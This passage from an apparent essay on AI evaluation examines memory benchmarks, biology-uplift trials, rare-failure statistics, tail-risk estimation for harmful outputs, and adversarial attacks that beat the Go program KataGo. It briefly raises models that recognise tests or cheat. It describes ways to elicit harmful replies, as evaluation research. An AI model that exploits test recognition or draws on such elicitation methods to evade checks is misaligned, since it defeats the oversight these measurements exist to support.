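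| Memory set-up | Public tests, % correct | Users' own facts, % correct when asked | Replies showing memory, % | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 19.7 | 44.9 | 23.6 | +0.02 |
| Plus top 10% of messages | 40.4 | 53.0 | 25.0 | +0.05 |
| Plus top 50% | 65.9 | 72.4 | 25.0 | +0.02 |
| Plus all messages | 70.1 | 78.8 | 22.2 | −0.04 |
| Plus search of top 10% | 40.6 | 49.2 | 27.8 | +0.04 |
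| Plus search of top 50% | 61.0 | 57.7 | 25.0 | −0.04 |
| Plus search of all | 63.7 | 62.2 | 26.4 | −0.02 |

The public tests are LoCoMo, LUFY and RealTalk, which ask direct questions, like LongMemEval. The researchers measured satisfaction in standard deviations from each user's own average. They used 1,270 sessions from 29 users, after excluding nine people who gave almost the same rating every time and two whose entries looked pasted or templated. Including these people gave the same result.

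Accuracy on the public tests more than tripled from the worst set-up to the best, but satisfaction stayed about the same. The difference in satisfaction between having every message and having only the summary was −0.06 (95 percent interval roughly −0.25 to 0.13). A large benefit from the extra memory is therefore unlikely, though the study could easily have missed a small one.

It would probably have missed a benefit that mattered a lot to users at the moments when they needed it. Users explicitly referred to an earlier conversation only 72 times, so this happened in fewer than 4 percent of sessions. If perfect memory had raised satisfaction by half a standard deviation in every one of those sessions, the overall average would have risen by about 0.02. The flat ratings may mostly show how seldom people call on a diary chatbot's memory. (People may also rely on it in ways that leave no explicit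 trace, which the researchers' search would have missed.)

Another possible reason is that the chatbot got no better at using memory, even in the sessions where memory mattered. In the table, the share of replies that showed any memory of what the user was referring to stayed between 22 and 28 percent, however much the model had been given to remember.

The flat ratings can still help a developer decide what to pay for. Supplying every earlier message took 22 times as much input per session as supplying the summary alone, and this product's users didn't rate it any higher.

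### Recalling a fact and using it

Sumida and colleagues turned the 72 moments into a benchmark, also called MemUse. In 62 of them the user mentioned something from before, and in the other ten the user asked whether Luke remembered something. The researchers wrote three to five questions about the relevant facts for each moment, 316 in all. The model answered 78.8 percent of the questions correctly when its input included every earlier message. Its replies to the users contained 7.9 percent of the same facts.

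In one case, a user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended, and the model replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind. But when asked directly, the model could name Bruno Mars and the four Japanese musicians from the earlier conversation.

The user had given the model a cue in every one of these moments, so the 7.9 percent doesn't measure what a model brings up without one. The figure also makes the model look worse than it was, because Luke's instructions asked for replies of one or two sentences and there were more than four facts per moment on average. The researchers' example of an ideal reply about the music names only one of the five artists.

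A fairer figure, though still poor, is the 22.2 percent of replies that showed any memory of the topic. Of the 72 replies, 28 were generic, 17 described memories with made-up details, and only six fully used what the user had said before. A user who got an invented memory would reasonably conclude that the chatbot no longer had the earlier conversation, even though the right details were in its input.

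The model had more trouble using those details than finding them. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers first had the model list relevant details from the old messages, then gave it the list as notes for its reply. The list contained the right facts in 48 of 73 cases (including one moment later dropped from the benchmark), but the reply left them out in 37 of those 48.

Newer models do better. GPT-5.5 showed memory in about half of its replies, and with every message available it reached 73 percent when told to check first for references to earlier conversations. Part of that gain is doubtful, because the same instruction raised its score by 16 points when it had only the summary, which seldom contained the details in question. The model that graded the replies may have given credit for phrases such as "as you mentioned". Human graders found these judgments hard too. One of the first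 two accepted 72 percent of the replies and the other accepted 23 percent, and a new pair agreed reasonably well only after going through worked examples together.

### Satisfaction as a criterion

The researchers also examined 48 sessions in which a user referred to the past and left a usable rating. User satisfaction had a correlation of 0.29 with whether the reply showed memory, but only 0.03 with accuracy on direct questions. The researchers cite this as a reason to test how models use memory in conversation.

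The evidence for that is thin. Only 11 of the 48 sessions contained a successful reply. The correlation of 0.29 is just significant (p = 0.046), but a regression that allows for differences between users gives p = 0.08, and a more cautious test gives p = 0.23. Recoding a single session can make the correlation non-significant. With so few sessions, the confidence interval around 0.03 runs from about −0.26 to 0.31, so the study can't show that using memory predicts satisfaction better than recalling facts does. Sumida and colleagues call the evidence moderate and don't claim that the successful replies caused the higher ratings.

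Users showed no sign of rewarding a chatbot for bringing up the past on its own. Luke did this 66 times, and users took up the topic in about 30 percent of the cases with ratings. In eight sessions the reminder came at a bad time, for example just after the user had started on something else, and satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below the user's average. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to score a memory system by how often it mentions old facts.

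Satisfaction is a sensible criterion for a diary companion, which is largely meant to be pleasant to talk to. But even there, satisfaction depends on much besides memory, and longer replies predicted high ratings more strongly than anything else the researchers measured. The participants were paid, and 37 of the 40 were women, so other users might respond differently.

User ratings would be a bad criterion for an agent that has to remember a prohibition, because users can't mark it down for losing an instruction until they notice the loss. Summer Yue was happy with her agent while she was trying it on a toy inbox, and would have rated it excellent then. The MemUse result shows that a system can get much better at answering questions about the past without getting any better at using that information. Because ratings can miss lost instructions, the result doesn't show that recall is unimportant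 in general.

### Biology tests as proxies for help to an attacker

Evaluators also use direct questions to estimate whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can run the actual experiment. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to dangerous work. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, comes closer to laboratory practice. It has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment or how to fix it.

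The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 percent on the parts of the Virology Capabilities Test they took, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent. The experts' score is low partly because each question lists four to ten statements and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. Someone guessing on a question with five statements would get it right one time in 32.

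In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Results like this helped persuade developers to add safeguards. But such a score is worrying only if a novice could get the same answers from the model, tell the good ones from the bad, and carry out the steps by hand.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested the part of this that can be done on a computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. The models often did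 better alone than when novices used them, so even on these tasks novices often didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

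The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and were among the best available at the time. The research team chose them for their scores on biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The models' safety filters were off, so refusals by the filters don't explain the result. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the language-model group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three.

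There were some signs of a smaller benefit. In the language-model group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the language-model group reached all but one of them, finishing the DNA assembly.

Over the eight weeks, participants without language models grew more convinced that the models would have helped them, while participants with language models grew less convinced that the models had helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

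### What nine completions can rule out

The trial had only nine completions, so its estimate is imprecise. The language-model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to a quarter or doubling them. Two more completions in the language-model group would have put it ahead. The trial is evidence against very large effects, since tripling the internet group's rate would have meant about 15 completions in the language-model group, which had four.

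Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent in the internet group and 40.4 percent in the other, much higher than the actual rates. Experts and people with strong forecasting records, whom they surveyed separately, expected 12 percent in the internet group and 27 percent in the other. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

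After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get more out of the data. They estimated that language models would make success at a typical new task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence itself, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Pooling makes sense if language models help with different tasks to a similar degree, but the researchers chose it once they knew that completions were scarce, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis.

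*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The numbers support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that models were useless to novices. The averages also provide little evidence about an unusually able or determined person.

Even so, the lower end of the interval in Zhang and colleagues' on-screen study (2.63) is just above the upper end of the laboratory study's interval. The difference can't come from comparing old models with new ones, because participants in the two studies used several of the same models. But the on-screen ratio measures accuracy on questions, while the laboratory ratio measures success at physical tasks. Some of the on-screen participants also had experience of writing prompts or evaluating models.

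### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If that were the only explanation, better models would not help much, and tests of what a model knows would keep overstating the danger.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was only part of the explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks, starting with the DNA assembly task. Before any lab work, this task requires choosing the right DNA fragments from a supplied set by comparing sequences.

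The trial's original scoring made laboratory work look like a bigger obstacle for the language-model group than it was. Of the 60 people in that group who requested materials, 56 were scored as asking for the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. Many had also requested extra fragments, and their notebooks showed which fragments they used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used a wrong combination and another four a wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, a rate of 41 percent rather than the 21 percent implied by the original scoring.

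The 41 percent figure may be too high, since people who picked the right fragments may have been more careful in general. Still, much of the failure happened at a step that needs no manual skill, and the models often gave wrong advice on it. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

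These were models that beat experts on tests, and the team had selected them partly for their scores on cloning problems, which involve this kind of DNA work. Hong and colleagues suggest that the wording of the questions matters. Experts write test questions in technical terms and include what is needed to answer them. A novice may leave out the decisive detail, and then can't tell that the answer is wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise found that the 2025 models coped much worse with poor prompts than 2026 models do. They add that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial. (SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has some stake in the view that model knowledge matters, but its recount rests on the participants' own notebooks.)

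If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, the trial is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with newer models. The best evidence is indirect, and it doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models on designing complete DNA assembly experiments. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a pass rate of 27 percent on writing full protocols. Given ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, it produced at least one working protocol for 36, but a novice holding ten protocols would have to know which one works. The typical errors were ones that an experienced biologist routinely checks for and a beginner doesn't. However, the trial's tasks were simplified, so a model could fail many of the benchmark's tasks and still be a good guide through the trial's.

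A repeat of the trial would therefore be very useful. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit. Their forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's estimates.

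### What a test question gives away

In both studies, the proxy measured the model's answers to questions that already identified some of the relevant information. A question about which artist Luke recommended indicates that an earlier conversation matters and which part of it to use. A troubleshooting question includes what the experimenter saw and makes clear that something has gone wrong. In use, the diary chatbot had to detect when earlier conversations were relevant without such a cue. In the laboratory, it was largely up to the novices to work out what to ask, supply the details and doubt confident wrong answers.

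This explains only part of the laboratory result, since some of it surely came from the novices' lack of laboratory practice. But it suggests that the gap between tests and laboratory could close without novices getting any better. A model that prompts the user for the missing sequence, or checks its own plan before presenting it, does work that the 2025 participants had to do themselves. Treating the gap as a permanent safety margin assumes that models won't improve at this work.

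The two studies also test different things. Sumida and colleagues varied how well one chatbot scored and found that satisfaction did not track the score, which is direct evidence about the proxy. Hong and colleagues compared novices who had language models with novices who did not. Their trial shows that high scores in 2025 did not come with a large benefit to novices, but it can't show whether a model with a higher score helps more, or how much more. That would take several trials, using models with different scores.

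In the meantime, evaluators could build better proxies from what these studies recorded. The 72 remarks in MemUse come from real users, and evaluators can put them to any new model. The questions novices asked in the laboratory, with their gaps and misunderstandings left in, would probably be a better test of a model's usefulness to beginners than questions written by virologists. However, the novices' follow-up messages responded to the old model's answers, so evaluators would need new participants to learn what novices ask after a better answer.

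## Can a high average score hide rare failures?

Even when a test is built from real users' questions, a model with an excellent average score can fail occasionally. If the model is an agent with permission to delete files, those few failures may matter more than everything else in the score.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p. It gets through n independent trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95 percent standard, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

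(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three. After 300 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that medical researchers have discussed the rule since 1975 and that drug regulators expect companies to use it when no cases of a suspected side effect appear in a trial. It also warns that this can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. The 1 percent is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower.

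Small failure rates also add up over a long job. A model that recalls correctly 99.9 percent of the time gets through 1,000 independent recalls without an error only about 37 percent of the time. It would need a failure rate of about one in 9,500 to succeed nine times in ten, and a tester would need about 28,000 trials without an error to show that the rate was that low.

These calculations assume that failures are independent. Suppose instead that the model recalls everything in 999 sessions out of 1,000 and nothing in the other one. Its average is still 99.9 percent, but now 99.9 percent of sessions are free of errors.

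Clustering makes a test less informative, though. Suppose 300 questions consist of 30 about each of ten documents, and the model either handles a document or doesn't. The tester has effectively run only ten trials, and ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26 percent. Failures may also cluster in one kind of input. Someone who works mainly with that kind will see them often, even if a test with few examples of it shows almost none.

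### Generating the rare cases on purpose

If testers suspect that certain inputs cause failures, they can have a program generate more of them. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, did this with a task that requires remembering a single bit. Each string alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction w means "write this bit to memory", i means "ignore this bit", and r means "read", so the bit after r must be the one most recently written. For example:

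w 1 i 0 i 0 r 1 w 0 i 1 r 0

The first read must return 1, because the two zeros before it were marked to be ignored. The second read must return 0, because a new write has replaced the 1. The string "w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0" breaks the rule, because the read returns 0 when the latest write was a 1.

Every string in the experiments had 256 instructions, each followed by a bit. The first instruction was always a write, the last was always a read, and the rest were random. The researchers trained networks on one mixture of instructions and tested them on two others, which they called sparse and dense. The last column of the table shows how often a read well into a string has no write among the 100 instructions before it.

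| Strings | Write | Read | Ignore | No write in the last 100 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1 in 38,000 |
| Sparse test | 1% | 1% | 98% | 37% |
| Dense test | 45% | 45% | 10% | practically never |

The training mixture can produce any valid string, so anything in the tests could also appear in training. The tests only make some cases far more common.

Transformers could score perfectly on new strings from the training mixture and still make scattered errors on both tests. The number of errors varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed, and even during a single run. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, made no errors in any of 100 runs, although it had only one layer and a twentieth of the training. LSTMs had failed to learn to copy 300 random letters in the experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, but a flip-flop string requires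 only one bit of memory.

A two-layer transformer can represent the correct solution, so the errors come from what the networks learn. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that attention spreads out over long inputs. If a network gives the right position 148 times as much weight as any other, that position gets 94 percent of the attention among 10 positions but only 37 percent among 250. The second reason applies to dense strings, where the last write is usually close and this spreading can't explain the errors. There the network has to give the most weight to the latest of many writes, and the researchers show that even attention focused on a single position can be on the wrong one.

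They trained 10,625 transformers in search of a remedy:

- Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings worked best by far. In 6 of 25 runs, the researchers found no errors at all.
- Larger networks, more training and more data of the original kind helped much less, and sometimes improved one test at the expense of the other.
- Randomly dropping half of the input representation during training, or rewarding the network for concentrating its attention, helped most on sparse strings. Fixed position encodings helped most on dense ones. Some of these changes cut errors by a factor of ten or more, but none reliably removed them.

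Each network was checked on more than 300,000 predictions, so by the rule of three, even a network that made no errors could have a true error rate of about one in 100,000. The best remedy also required knowing which cases were rare and difficult. Those cases are easy to identify when a string has only three instructions, but it's much harder to list the unusual ways a permission might be revoked in an email thread.

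### Do current models still make these errors?

Liu and colleagues also gave flip-flop tasks, written in ordinary language, to language models with around 10 billion parameters. The models could do the tasks but made rare errors, which became more common with longer inputs. The researchers hypothesize that the same weakness causes some of the mistakes language models make about information in their own input. They say this would be difficult to test because large models differ from small networks in so many other ways.

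*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4 and the larger Llama 3 model could keep track of repeated updates if they wrote out intermediate steps, while weaker models failed after a certain number of updates. All of those models are old, and no one seems to have repeated the test on the models of 2026.

The closest recent evidence comes from StateBench's new-values items, which resemble flip-flop strings with more variables. These items showed the same contrast between small transformers and a fixed-state design. The four frontier models did well on them, but that doesn't rule out rare errors.

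There is also reason to expect odd failures in particular situations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that models handle the removal of an object by attaching a general "removed" tag to it. The researchers used this finding to predict several kinds of failure and confirmed that they occur. Cancelling the tag partly fixed the problem.

### Estimating what sampling can't reach

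The designers know how often each kind of string occurs, so they can convert error rates on sparse strings into error rates on ordinary ones. Suppose a transformer gets 1 percent of reads wrong when there was no write in the last 100 instructions. In the training mixture, those errors would occur in about one in 3.8 million reads.

Importance sampling makes this conversion general. Let p(x) be how often an input x occurs naturally. The tester draws inputs from another distribution, q, which produces failures more often, and gives each failure a weight to compensate:

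failure rate = average over inputs from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if the model fails on x, otherwise 0)

For example, suppose a failing input occurs naturally once in a million inputs, but once in a hundred under q. Each time it comes up, it counts as 0.0001 of a failure. In 10,000 draws from q, it should come up about 100 times, for a total of 0.01. Dividing that by 10,000 gives the natural rate of one in a million.

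Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input, such as a string of Spanish word fragments, would make a particular token the model's top prediction. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these cases even once. To get the true figures, the researchers ran 4.3 billion inputs. (At one in a billion, that yields only about four cases, so the figures for the rarest tokens are rough.)

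They chose q using two methods. The first made individual input tokens more likely if they pushed the model towards the target. The second took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could exploit combinations of tokens. The first method did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones.

Importance sampling doesn't work if it never finds an input that makes the model fail. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. They therefore also tried extrapolating from activations, the numbers the network computes internally.

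Their main method of this kind splits the activation just before the output into two parts, a and b. It then combines the a from each sampled input with the b from every other:

estimated probability = (number of pairs where aᵢ + bⱼ gives the target token) / n²

Suppose the target appears only when both parts of a sample take unusual values, each of which occurs one time in 10,000. In 65,536 samples, each unusual value should appear six or seven times, but the two will probably never appear together. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion pairs, about 43 of which have both unusual values, so the target's estimated probability is one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent, but can be badly wrong if they aren't.

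Both kinds of importance sampling beat this method, which beat fitting a bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Wu and Hilton measured the error of each estimate as r − ln(r) − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The error is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because many estimates were zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, so the comparison makes the methods look better than they are.

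*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) objects that nobody would know those true probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave the rarest tokens a probability of zero, which is no more useful than a test that finds no failures. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. It makes its two parts uncorrelated, but they may still depend on each other.

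Their own method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, generates variations on them, raises the threshold and repeats. If one in ten passes each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but more scattered. Recombination still did better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, because it tends to overestimate, which may be preferable in a safety test. The staged method also depends on a statistical description of the activations, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to errors in that description.

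These experiments used tiny models and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton point out that a dangerous single token would be easy to filter out, and that the outputs people worry about are long texts or plans.

### Rare answers from larger models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to complete answers from open models with roughly a billion parameters or more. They kept the question fixed and studied how randomly sampled answers to it varied. The table shows the percentage of 313 harmful requests that got a harmful answer in the model's single most predictable reply, and the percentage that got at least one in 10,000 random replies.

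| Model | Single reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama and Qwen tie on single replies, but Llama does worse when asked repeatedly. The usual test, which scores single replies, would have missed this difference and most of the risk.

A language model judged whether the replies were harmful, and its mistakes matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer at least once. The low figure for Olmo suggests the judge made this mistake much less often, at least on Olmo's replies. But measuring failures that occur once in a million replies requires a judge that makes mistakes less often than that.

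To reduce the number of replies needed, the researchers altered each model's activations to make an unsafe version, sampled replies from that version, and weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

The method becomes harder to use as replies get longer, because the weights multiply at every token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1 percent at each token, always in the same direction, the weight after 1,000 tokens differs from 1 by a factor of about 21,000. A few replies can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the unsafe version write only the beginning of a reply, but the problem would be severe for an agent's session of 100,000 tokens.

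Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do not use a second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They pause the original model partway through its replies, copy those that seem headed for a failure, and drop some of the others. A reply that stood for 1 percent of the total probability might become ten copies that each stand for 0.1 percent. The estimated failure rate is right on average however they choose which replies to copy, though a poor choice makes it noisier.

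Even a precise estimate of how often a model fails on a question applies only to that exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. To predict failures in use, a developer also has to estimate the risk from questions that nobody has asked yet.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query with a tiny elicitation probability may never cause a visible failure in testing, but small probabilities add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63 percent chance that it will appear at least once.

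The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then assume that the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the predicted score back into a probability. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, gives a reason to expect such a line for many distributions.

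Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 about one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third in size, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60.

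The main tests covered two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. For each query, they usually measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text, which they could calculate without sampling. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 percent of the time. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, the figure was 72 percent.

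The average forecast error over all combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72 percent of forecasts were off by less than one order, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these large errors were in forecasts of very small probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones.

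A smaller experiment, closer to real use, sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. This may have been an easier problem because the probabilities were larger.

The forecasts depend on the line continuing beyond the data, and a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries were in the test. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts for at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, but a popular model handles billions. The forecasts also assume that later queries resemble those in the test, so they don't account for users who find new uses for a model or attackers who adapt to it.

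Angell and colleagues note that this earlier work relied on hand-picked texts and key terms, and that their own estimates can replace these. In their experiments, estimates for a test set of queries also predicted the average and worst-case harm on new queries. The two methods could therefore work well together, with one measuring each query's risk and the other extending the results to more queries.

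### When the answer key is wrong

According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, medical reviewers who read that a drug caused no side effects should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them and how many patients took the drug. Benchmarks have a related problem when scores are high, because errors in the answer key can outnumber the model's own. If 5 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95 percent, and one that fails on 2 percent of questions will score about 93, a shortfall that is easy to blame entirely on the key.

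Developers often do this when they retire a saturated benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues tested whether the developers were right in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed bad questions, such as a maths problem that mentions ten cattle stalls and then twenty. The table shows the average number of errors per model before and after this cleaning.

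| Benchmark | Questions before | Errors before | Questions after | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple maths) | 300 | 18.8 | 273 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 300 | 10.1 | 274 | 5.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 56.2 | 164 | 9.9 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 16.6 | 195 | 15.0 |

About half of the apparent errors on GSM8K were real, so the true failure rate was 1.9 percent. On Winograd, almost all of the apparent errors were real. The cleaning probably missed some bad questions, because the researchers inspected a question only if at least one model disagreed with the answer key.

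Generated tasks did well in this check. Two of the three logic sets written by programs contained no bad questions, but the researchers removed 9 of the 200 questions in the third. A program can calculate the right answer and still word the question badly.

Even with a clean answer key, detecting rare failures takes many trials. OpenAI's o1, the most reliable model in the study, correctly answered all 694 questions in four of the cleaned maths sets. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such questions could still be as high as about 0.4 percent.

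The remaining errors also followed patterns. Three models almost always gave the first event when asked which of two events happened second. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a division result that was already a whole number, so it answered 738 buses when 737 were enough. Vendrow and colleagues found a single example of each mistake by reading the models' reasoning, then wrote programs to generate similar questions. The three models failed on more than 85 percent of the questions about events, and Claude failed on about 20 percent of the divisions when the correct answer was a prime number. These models are from 2025 or earlier, but the procedure works for any model. Testers also don't have to guess every rare case in advance, since they can use one real failure to decide what to generate.

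## Do synthetic scores hold when inputs are hostile or the model recognises the test?

Someone who wants a model to fail can use one failure to generate hundreds like it, just as testers can. A stranger who emails an agent chooses part of what it reads, so a low failure rate on random inputs is little protection if the stranger can find the inputs that make it fail. Scores can also be misleading if the model has trained on similar items, behaves differently when it recognises a test, or cheats.

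### Average and worst-case performance

The rule of three puts a limit on the failure rate averaged over the inputs that a tester draws:

average failure rate = Σ P(x) × (1 if the model fails on x, otherwise 0)

Here P(x) is how often the tester's program produces input x. An opponent can ignore these frequencies. An opponent who finds an input on which the model always fails can send it every time and see a failure rate of 100 percent.

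Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 random bits, and testing shows that the failure rate is below one in a million. There are about 10³⁰ such strings, so the model could still fail on up to 10²⁴ of them.

An opponent may also need far fewer tries than random sampling to find an input that makes the model fail. Suppose the model fails only when 20 particular bits have the right values, which happens in about one random string in a million. An opponent who knows which bits matter, and can tell whether each change brings the model closer to failing, needs to try at most 20 changes.

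### Go programs that lose to weak players

In the best-known demonstration, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go at the time. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had faced an opponent that was trying to win throughout its training.

The researchers trained an adversary program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Like any player, it could only place stones or pass, but it could query KataGo's network when planning its moves. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. After they blocked this with a fixed rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

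Another adversary, trained against the patched version, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent, often until one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

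Yet human amateurs beat the adversary. It plays Go poorly but is very good at exploiting one weakness in KataGo, which no ranking based on ordinary games would have revealed. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90 percent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where this attack was under way. An updated network won all 50 of its games against the original adversary. The researchers then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo examined far more positions per move than before.

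*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later defences in the same way, by training adversaries against each one.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| More training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 4,096 | 4% |
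| A transformer in place of KataGo's usual network | 65,536 | 78% |

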